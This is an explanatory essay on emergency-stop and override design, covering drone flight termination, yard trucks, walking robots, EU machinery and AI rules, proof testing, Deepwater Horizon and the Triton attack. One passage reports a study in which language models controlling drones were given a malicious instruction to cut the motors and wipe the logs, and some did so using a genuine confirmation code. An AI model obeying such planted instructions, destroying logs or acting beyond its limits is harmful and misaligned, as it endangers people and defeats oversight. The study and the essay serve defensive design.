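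The command came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where a team was testing a transmitter for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month. Flight International reported that ranges had to coordinate their frequencies only with others in the same training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different ones. That rule was inadequate for an aircraft flying so high. Over flat ground, a receiver *h* metres up can pick up a transmitter about 4.1 × √*h* kilometres away, which is 130 kilometres at 1,000 metres but about 460 at 41,000 feet (12,500 metres). The aviation journalist Guy Norris reported that the transmitter was more than 250 kilometres away.

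Norris also said that the system listened for three tones. If the first, a constant monitoring tone, stopped, the aircraft would return and land. The second armed the termination system, and the third prevented it from acting. The manufacturer's programme manager said that the aircraft was banking when the false signal arrived, and that the turn briefly cut off the tone that should have blocked termination.

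The accounts partly conflict. Flight International later reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight, which leaves the source of the blocking tone unclear. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) reports that the aircraft received both the arm and the destruct commands, and does not mention a lost tone. In both accounts, the receiver acted on a signal from a range not involved in the flight.

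If the manufacturer's account is right, the blocking tone was a poor safeguard. An aircraft in a turn can easily lose a radio signal for a moment, and losing this one even briefly allowed an irreversible action. The monitoring tone was a better design, because losing it would only have sent the aircraft home.

The flight was due to be the last with that radio-operated system, and the Air Force then removed it from the remaining aircraft, which had another termination system built in. The accident also started a search for a more secure system for other vehicles. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) explains that the common systems of the time used unencrypted sequences of tones. In November 2001, a second false termination, of an Army missile about 55 seconds into its flight, added to the pressure to find a more secure system.

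The replacement sends encrypted digital messages. Tow shows two receivers on the vehicle, with separate power supplies, and a logic unit that monitors them and issues a preset command if both fail. Tow and Arce (2008), in *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, describe a demonstration in which the system brought down an air-to-air missile as intended. The system first flew with production equipment in July 2010, more than 11 years after the accident. By March 2011 it had completed about 80 ground and flight tests without a failure. That is encouraging, but a system that failed 3.7% of tests would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 80.

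Encryption alone might not have saved the Global Hawk. The Nellis team was preparing to control an aircraft of the same type, and if both ranges had used the same key, the command would have passed the check. The command also has to specify which aircraft it is for.

Some rockets no longer need a radio command to terminate their flight. A Falcon 9 launched on 19 February 2017 carried an automatic system that determines whether the rocket has strayed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. Attackers cannot trigger such a system with a forged command, and it still works if the radio link is lost. But an error in the rocket's own position estimate matters much more, because no officer on the ground has to agree before the system acts. A false termination is worse still with a crew on board. NASA (2023) warns that commercially available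 termination systems, designed to protect the public, lack the controls against accidental activation that a crewed launch needs.

### Who may send a stop?

Authentication would have protected the Global Hawk from a signal meant for something else. But on the yard truck, authentication could kill someone if a worker had to find a key card while the trailer rolled towards his colleague.

The railway example used *g* for the share of stop signals that are genuine, *H* for the harm of ignoring a genuine one and *D* for the cost of obeying a false one. Suppose a check catches every false signal but also rejects a share *ε* of the genuine ones, because of a lost card or an expired key. The check does more good than harm only if

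*g·ε·H < (1 − g)·D*.

Suppose nine in ten signals are genuine. If ignoring a genuine stop is 10,000 times as harmful as obeying a false one, which is plausible for a truck at walking pace, the check is worthwhile only if it rejects fewer than one in 90,000 genuine stops. Few key cards are that reliable. If the two harms are equal, as they might be for an expensive aircraft over empty desert, the check can reject up to one in nine genuine stops and still be worthwhile. The truck's handles therefore need no key, but a command that destroys an aircraft needs one.

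The truck's remote stop seems to need both qualities, because it has to be easy for the operator to use and useless to a stranger who wants to interfere. The designer can mostly achieve this by authenticating the permission to move instead of the stop. The control room sends each receiver a stream of signed messages that allow the truck to keep moving, and the receiver opens the loop when they cease. The operator stops the truck by pressing a button that cuts off the stream. A lost key also stops the truck, whereas with a signed stop command it would leave the operator unable to stop it. Someone who wants to keep the truck moving has to forge the messages. A stranger can still stop the truck by jamming the radio, which the yard has to accept. An attacker inside the control room can keep the stream going, so the monitor and the handles are still needed.

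This doesn't suit a machine that is dangerous to stop. Losing contact should trigger only a mild response from such a machine, such as flying home, and a drastic response should need an explicit, authenticated command. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a system that follows this division. Language models fly drones through a server that checks every command. The server accepts emergency orders to land or return home without confirmation. If a model orders it to cut the motors, the server first replies with a description of the consequences and a one-time code, and the model must repeat the order with that code. If the server's information about the drone is missing or out of date, it still accepts orders to land, return or hold position, but refuses orders to take off or go somewhere new.

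The confirmation step had two weaknesses. Ramos Silva and Burke found that a second command in their own software cut the motors without asking for a code, and they fixed it. In simulated flights, they also gave the models a malicious instruction to cut the motors and wipe the logs. The server rejected every forged code, but some models requested a genuine one, received it and cut the motors. Because the code went to the same model the check was supposed to restrain, the check guarded against mistakes but did little to stop a model that kept trying. Only the fixed limits on height, speed and area held every time. The researchers suggest a second step outside the model's own channel. In the yard, a supervisor could confirm the command on a separate device.

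### When cutting the power is dangerous

Ramos Silva and Burke also tested a last resort that bypassed the server and the language model. They tried it on two real quadcopters hovering in a netted cage. When a safety pilot flicked a switch on his radio transmitter, the motors stopped and both drones fell. One rolled over on the way down but landed upright and undamaged.

The two filmed drops show that the switch worked, but they are too few to show how often it would fail. The pilot also disarmed the drone through its autopilot, the computer that keeps it stable, so the switch would still work if the server were lost but perhaps not if the autopilot froze. The truck's loop avoids this problem by cutting the motor's supply directly.

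Letting the drones fall was acceptable because they flew in a cage. The server limited them to a height of 3 metres, and an object dropped from there hits the ground at about 28 kilometres an hour. From 100 metres, ignoring air resistance, a drone would fall for 4.5 seconds and hit the ground at nearly 160. If it had been flying at 15 metres a second, it would land about 68 metres further on, where the pilot might not be able to see who was underneath.

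An aircraft needs a last resort that replaces the faulty software and keeps the power on. In Giacomossi and colleagues' design, a monitor orders a landing if satellite positioning becomes poor and a return to base if the radio heartbeat stops. The monitor has to act faster than a person could. For a 10-kilogram, six-rotor drone with one faulty motor, their formula gives about 0.09 seconds before the drone tilts too far to recover. Cutting the motors is the final step, for a drone that is heading for people and that neither the pilot nor the monitor can turn. A parachute with its own battery and trigger would make that step much less dangerous if the drone were high enough for it to open.

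A two-legged robot also falls when it loses power, because it balances by constantly adjusting its motors. If it weighs 70 kilograms, the fall endangers anyone standing next to it. Brakes that lock the joints would keep it from crumpling, but a stiff robot caught in mid-stride can still topple over. It is safer for the robot to crouch or sit before losing power. This is a category 1 stop, and it needs the same independent timer as the truck's. If crouching takes 1.5 seconds, the timer can cut the power after two, whether or not the robot has crouched. If the robot is already gripping someone's arm, two seconds is too long to wait, and locked joints would hold the arm where it is. Its grip should therefore release without power, even if its legs lock.

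A four-legged robot can stand more stably and is closer to the ground, so it may only need to lower its body. On a staircase, though, it could slide down onto anyone following it.

Road vehicles can stop without falling over, but where they stop may be dangerous. A lorry travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about nine seconds and 129 metres to stop. If it stops in the middle lane of a motorway, the drivers behind may hit it. Reaching the hard shoulder would be safer, but to get there after its main computer has failed, the lorry still needs steering, brakes and some information about where the road goes.

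One solution is to prepare the stop before anything goes wrong. Several times a second, the main computer works out a short path to a safe place and sends it to a second computer, which has its own battery and its own connection to the steering and brakes. If the main computer fails or somebody triggers the last-resort stop, the second computer follows the latest path. That path soon goes out of date, because another car may move into it, so the second computer needs at least a simple obstacle sensor. An attacker who controls the main computer could also send a dangerous path, so the second computer should check that the path stays on the road and ends in a standstill, and brake in a straight line if it doesn't.

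This loses some of the simplicity that made the yard truck's loop trustworthy. An engineer can check the loop's few switches in an afternoon, but a second computer that steers across two lanes has software and sensors that can themselves fail. The loop is the better choice for a vehicle that works at walking pace behind a fence.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and comes close to several parts of this design. In the consolidated text of May 2026, the European Union (2026) lists four situations in which remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically and immediately:

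- the driver loses control
- the machine receives a stop signal
- the machine detects a fault in a part that matters for safety
- no "validation signal" arrives within a specified time.

The fourth matches the truck's stream of permissions, whether the signal is sent by radio or cable. The regulation lets the manufacturer set the length of time. An immediate stop also suits a truck or crane better than a two-legged robot. But the same provision requires the machine to prevent "potentially dangerous operation", and a designer could cite that requirement to justify having the robot crouch first.

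Autonomous mobile machinery must also work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles near it, or both if the risk requires it. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when a remote supervisor has ordered the action, so a supervisor cannot switch off the yard truck's obstacle detection by ordering it forward. A steering failure must not affect the machine's safety, which for the truck means keeping its speed low enough to stop before it drifts into anything.

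If the remote supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. How strict this rule is depends on what "active" means. The European Union defines supervision as "non permanent", so presumably a person need not watch all the time. But if the function counts as inactive whenever its link is down, the machine must stop every time the link is lost, even if the machine is in an empty, fenced yard.

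The regulation's "fully independent" emergency brake control must also be "easily accessible". A handle on the side of the truck is accessible when the truck is parked, but not when it is moving at 15 kilometres an hour. To meet both conditions, a manufacturer would probably need a second remote channel as well as the handle. Machinery must also have switches that isolate it from all its energy sources, and these must be lockable where reconnection could endanger people. Circuits that hold parts in place may stay connected, but the truck's separate steering supply could do so only if the manufacturer could show that it served a similar purpose.

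Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee any AI system the Act classes as high-risk. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement matters for drones and walking robots because it means that cutting power is not a sufficient stop if the machine would then fall on someone.

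These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws cover. The maker of a yard truck would first have to establish whether its driving software is high-risk and, if so, whether the Act or the machinery rules govern it.

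Article 14 does not require the stop to be independent of the system it stops. An on-screen button that sends the driving software a request to halt could arguably satisfy it, as long as the software halted during the assessment. For a machine that can injure people, the manufacturer would do better to follow the machinery rule and connect the button to something the software cannot control.

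## How can operators know that the override still works?

Most faults in the yard truck's driving software show up quickly because the software steers and brakes all day, but the last-resort stop may go unused for a year. If a relay in the remote-stop receiver sticks closed in February, the truck keeps shunting trailers, and the first person to notice may be the operator who needs the stop in November. Teaching notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explain that many safety systems act only on demand, so a failure can stay hidden until somebody needs the system or tests it.

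A fault in the truck's last-resort stop can stay hidden only if it leaves the truck free to move, as a welded contact or a seized air valve does. Engineers call such a fault a dangerous undetected failure if the truck's automatic self-tests don't report it.

### Four kinds of confirmation

An operator who sends a stop command can get four kinds of confirmation back. Each can arrive while a serious fault remains.

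| Confirmation | What it shows | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The truck received the message | The radio link and the receiver work | Logic that rejects the command, and anything beyond it |
| The truck accepted the command | The precedence logic chose the stop | A shorted wire or a stuck valve |
| The actuator moved | The valve opened and the brake pressure changed | Oily brake linings, or ice under the wheels |
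| The truck stopped | Its measured speed is zero | A faulty speed sensor, or a dead back-up channel |

The man behind the trailer needs the truck to stop, but the other three confirmations help a mechanic find the fault. If the truck accepted the command but the brake pressure never changed, the mechanic should look at the wiring and the valve. The operator's screen should therefore show all four confirmations separately, with the time of each.

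Even a speed reading of zero doesn't prove that the override worked. If the wheels lock on ice, a wheel sensor reads zero while the truck slides, though a camera on a nearby building would show it moving. The truck may also have stopped because the onboard controller braked for an obstacle just as the operator pressed the button. To rule that out, the operator should test the stop in a clear lane, with the controller commanded to keep driving.

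### How often to test

Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate of *λ* per hour, and somebody tests the stop every *τ* hours. The stop works just after a successful test. The probability that it has since failed rises steadily to about *λτ* just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

*PFD = λτ/2*

PFD is the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that it is also the average share of time that the stop is out of order.

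At one failure per million hours, yearly tests give 0.000001 × 8,760/2, or about 0.0044, so the stop would fail about once in 230 demands. Monthly tests give about 0.00037, or once in 2,700. These are averages over many trucks. Most trucks never lose their stop, but one that does runs without it for an average of about six months before a yearly test finds the fault.

Nearly every test finds no failure, even when the part is tested for decades. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a part with two failures per million hours would pass about 56 yearly tests before its first failure. A manager who has seen ten clean results may decide that the tests are a waste of money. But if the yard truck's override, at one failure per million hours, went ten years without a test, its average probability of failing on demand would rise to about 0.044, or one demand in 23.

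If two channels are tested on the same day, both are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the next test. If they fail independently, the average probability that both are down is *(λτ)²/3*, a third more than the product of their separate averages. With yearly tests this is about 2.6 in 100,000. Testing one channel in January and the other in July reduces it to about 1.6 in 100,000, although the risk from common-cause failures is usually larger than either figure.

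The simple formula works only while *λτ* is small, and it leaves out repair time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the international standard's fuller version, which includes repair time and the failures that self-tests detect. Neither version accounts for sabotage between tests, such as an attacker disabling a stop the day after it passes.

### What a test can miss

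The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test may be impractical or even dangerous. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a white paper from a maker of industrial control systems, therefore adds a term for the faults that tests miss. If a test finds a share *C* of the faults, and the rest stay hidden for the system's whole working life of *L* hours, then

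*PFD = C·λτ/2 + (1 − C)·λL/2*.

The table applies this to a stop with one failure per million hours and a working life of 20 years.

| Time between tests | Tests find every fault | Tests find 90% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0044 | 0.0127 |
| One month | 0.00037 | 0.0091 |

If the tests find every fault, testing monthly instead of yearly makes the stop 12 times less likely to fail. If they miss one fault in ten, monthly testing reduces the probability of failure by less than a third, so the owner would gain more from a test that finds more faults than from running the same test more often.

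BP's refinery in Texas City had an alarm to warn operators of a high liquid level in a drum. Technicians tested it every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) notes that this method hid a defect in the float. In 2005 the alarm did not sound before an explosion. The manufacturer had recommended raising the liquid level instead, which would have tested whether the float rose with it.

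A yard worker could make a similar mistake by pressing the stop button on a parked truck and listening for the hiss of air. That tests the button, the wire and the valve, but it doesn't test whether the brakes can stop a loaded trailer.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas rose from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig above it, killing eleven people. A stack of large valves on the seabed, called a blowout preventer, should have sealed the well. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut the drill pipe and close off the well. Cables carried the crew's commands to two control pods on the stack, one blue and one yellow, and either pod could operate the ram.

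According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's reconstruction, the crew tried to stop the flow at about 9:43 pm by closing the upper annular, a rubber ring that squeezes around the pipe, but it closed without sealing. A good seal would have raised the pressure in the drill pipe above 5,000 pounds per square inch, but the pressure stayed between 400 and 1,800. At about 9:47 another valve did seal the well, and the pressure rose. The pressure gauge reading therefore showed whether closing a valve had actually sealed the well.

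The control panel was less reliable. Witnesses said it showed the lower annular closed, but investigators found that valve open after they recovered the stack.

The first explosions on the Deepwater Horizon came at about 9:49. Between 9:52 and 9:56, a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the shear ram and released the rig from the well. According to the forensic report, quoted in *More on the Deepwater Horizon BOP failure* (2011) on the offshore safety blog Bud's Offshore Energy, somebody saw lights flashing on the panel, which meant that the sequence had started. Nobody reported a steady light, which would have meant that the pods had confirmed a completed step. The investigators concluded that the command probably never reached the seabed. The blog post suggests that they may have dismissed too quickly the possibility that the sequence started and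 then broke off.

The *Chief Counsel's Report* of the US national commission on the oil spill says the cables ran close to one of the main explosion sites and probably did not survive. In Reuters' *Rig worker recalls race to trigger emergency system* (2010), the supervisor at the panel gives another reason for the failure, which is that the system lacked the hydraulic pressure to operate. The explosion may have damaged both the cables and the hydraulic supply.

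The blowout preventer also had an automatic backup called the deadman. If the pods lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig, they were supposed to close the shear ram using their own batteries and stored hydraulic fluid.

Investigators disagree about whether the deadman closed the ram that night. BP's investigation, which Bud's Offshore Energy (2010) summarises, found that faults in both pods very likely prevented the deadman from working. BP believed a different automatic system closed the ram on 22 April, after a remotely operated underwater vehicle cut a rod to trigger it. Transocean, the rig's owner, said the deadman had worked and the blue pod's battery might have run down afterwards. The *Chief Counsel's Report*, published in 2011 before the forensic tests were complete, called the question unclear.

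Using later test results, the Chemical Safety Board concluded that the deadman probably did close the ram, by luck. Bad wiring had drained a battery in the blue pod, so that pod was dead. In the yellow pod, the valve that started the ram had two coils, either of which could open it. They were miswired and worked against each other, so the valve would have stayed shut with both switched on. But a second flat battery had probably disabled one coil, which left the other free to open the valve. The ram then closed on a pipe that had buckled to one side, cut only part of it and failed to seal the well.

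This is the best-supported account because it uses the fullest evidence, but the Board does not rule out every alternative. The evidence had to be corrected because, in the first round of tests, investigators thought their equipment was powering one coil when it was powering both, and vice versa. Anyone who tests a stop should also check the test equipment.

### Why nobody found the faults

The *Chief Counsel's Report* found no evidence that the crew had tested the deadman before lowering the blowout preventer to the seabed. The manufacturer recommended replacing the batteries at least once a year, but company records suggested that those in one pod were two and a half years old. In November 2007, the crew had found all the batteries in one pod dead.

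American rules required weekly tests of the shear ram but no test of the deadman. The crew could meet the requirement by closing the ram at low pressure, using a different valve from the one needed in an emergency. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator had warned that if the deadman's batteries or electronics failed, the first sign would be that it did not work when somebody needed it.

A test of the whole deadman could have missed the faults too, because either pod could close the ram and the test would have succeeded with only one pod working. The Chemical Safety Board criticised an industry standard issued after the accident for allowing this kind of test. The manufacturer's factory test instead checked each pod's two computers separately, and the Board says the faulty wiring could not have passed it.

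The yard truck's two remote-stop receivers need separate tests for the same reason. The tester should cut off the permission messages to one receiver while the other still gets them. If the truck stops, the receiver that was cut off works. The tester then repeats the test with the other receiver. Cutting off both at once would show only that at least one works.

### A key in the wrong position

The FBI reports that in June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers shut down equipment in an emergency, a job similar to that of the yard truck's monitor. The US government has attributed Triton to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

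The controllers had a key switch that blocked reprogramming in the "run" position and allowed it in the "program" position. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a finding by the security company Dragos that the switch was in the "program" position during the attack. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* says only that the plant had allegedly left it there.

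An engineer can easily forget to turn such a key back, because the plant keeps running as usual. An ordinary emergency shutdown test may also pass, since it checks whether the controller stops the equipment, not whether a stranger could change its program. The switch's position therefore needs its own alarm. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends showing one on operators' screens whenever the switch is in the "program" position. It also recommends removing the key and keeping it secure.

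The alarm should have its own contact on the switch and its own wire to the control room, because an attacker who reprogrammed the controller might also change what it reported. Because the alarm will also sound during legitimate maintenance, staff may learn to ignore it. An engineer could silence it for a planned period, such as two hours, but it would then sound again until somebody checked the switch. If the yard's technicians need two hours a year to change the monitor's limits, turning the key back afterwards keeps the monitor closed to reprogramming for more than 99.9% of the year, although an attacker could still wait for those two hours.

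### A drill without warning

These tests and alarms check the equipment, but a person usually has to decide to use it. For blowout preventers, the Chemical Safety Board says it is difficult to expect fewer than one failure in 100 once the human response is counted. If people at the yard failed at that rate, the truck's total probability of failure would be about 0.014 with yearly tests and 0.010 with monthly ones. Training the operators could therefore help more than testing the equipment every month.

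When the chief engineer on the Deepwater Horizon asked the supervisor at the panel whether he had activated the emergency disconnect, the supervisor replied that he needed approval first, according to AP's *Workers describe bureaucracy, technical failures before Gulf rig exploded*. Oil & Gas IQ's *Gavels in the Gulf* reports Transocean's argument that the captain was right to wait for the rig's manager because the drill crew were already trying to close the well, which was better than disconnecting at once. That may have been a reasonable judgement, but the cables were probably intact only until the explosions, so a rule about who may press the button should account for how long the button is likely to work.

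A drill can show whether people would hesitate in this way. The yard closes a lane, sends an empty truck along it at walking pace and cuts the main command channel without warning the operators. An instructor walks at a safe distance with a separate stop that the drill does not affect.

In the first run, the whole link goes silent. The truck's timeout should stop it before anyone can react, so this run tests the preset response but not the people. In a second run, the truck ignores stop commands from the main channel while heartbeats continue and the screen looks normal. The operator has to notice that the truck has not obeyed, then use the back-up channel.

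The instructor times each step until the truck stops. Suppose the operator takes 4 seconds to realise that the truck is still moving, spends 7 seconds pressing the same button again and asking a supervisor, and needs 3 seconds to reach the back-up switch. At 1.4 metres a second, the truck travels nearly 20 metres before the operator sends the back-up command. Operators who have standing permission to use the switch, and who have practised reaching for it after one failed attempt, could cut that distance by almost half.

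Drills should include night shifts and new staff, and the yard should plan for the slowest drill times as well as the average. A run of successful drills, like the 80 clean tests of the flight-termination system, proves less than it seems to. Even 20 in a row would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 14%.

The yard must never disable its only working stop for a drill. A presentation published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, describes a drillship whose crew cut the power and hydraulic pressure to its blowout preventer to test the deadman. While both were off, somebody accidentally took the ship off automatic positioning, and the crew could not use the emergency disconnect.

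After the drill, a technician should reconnect the main channel and use it to stop the moving truck once more. Otherwise the truck could return to work with the channel still disconnected.
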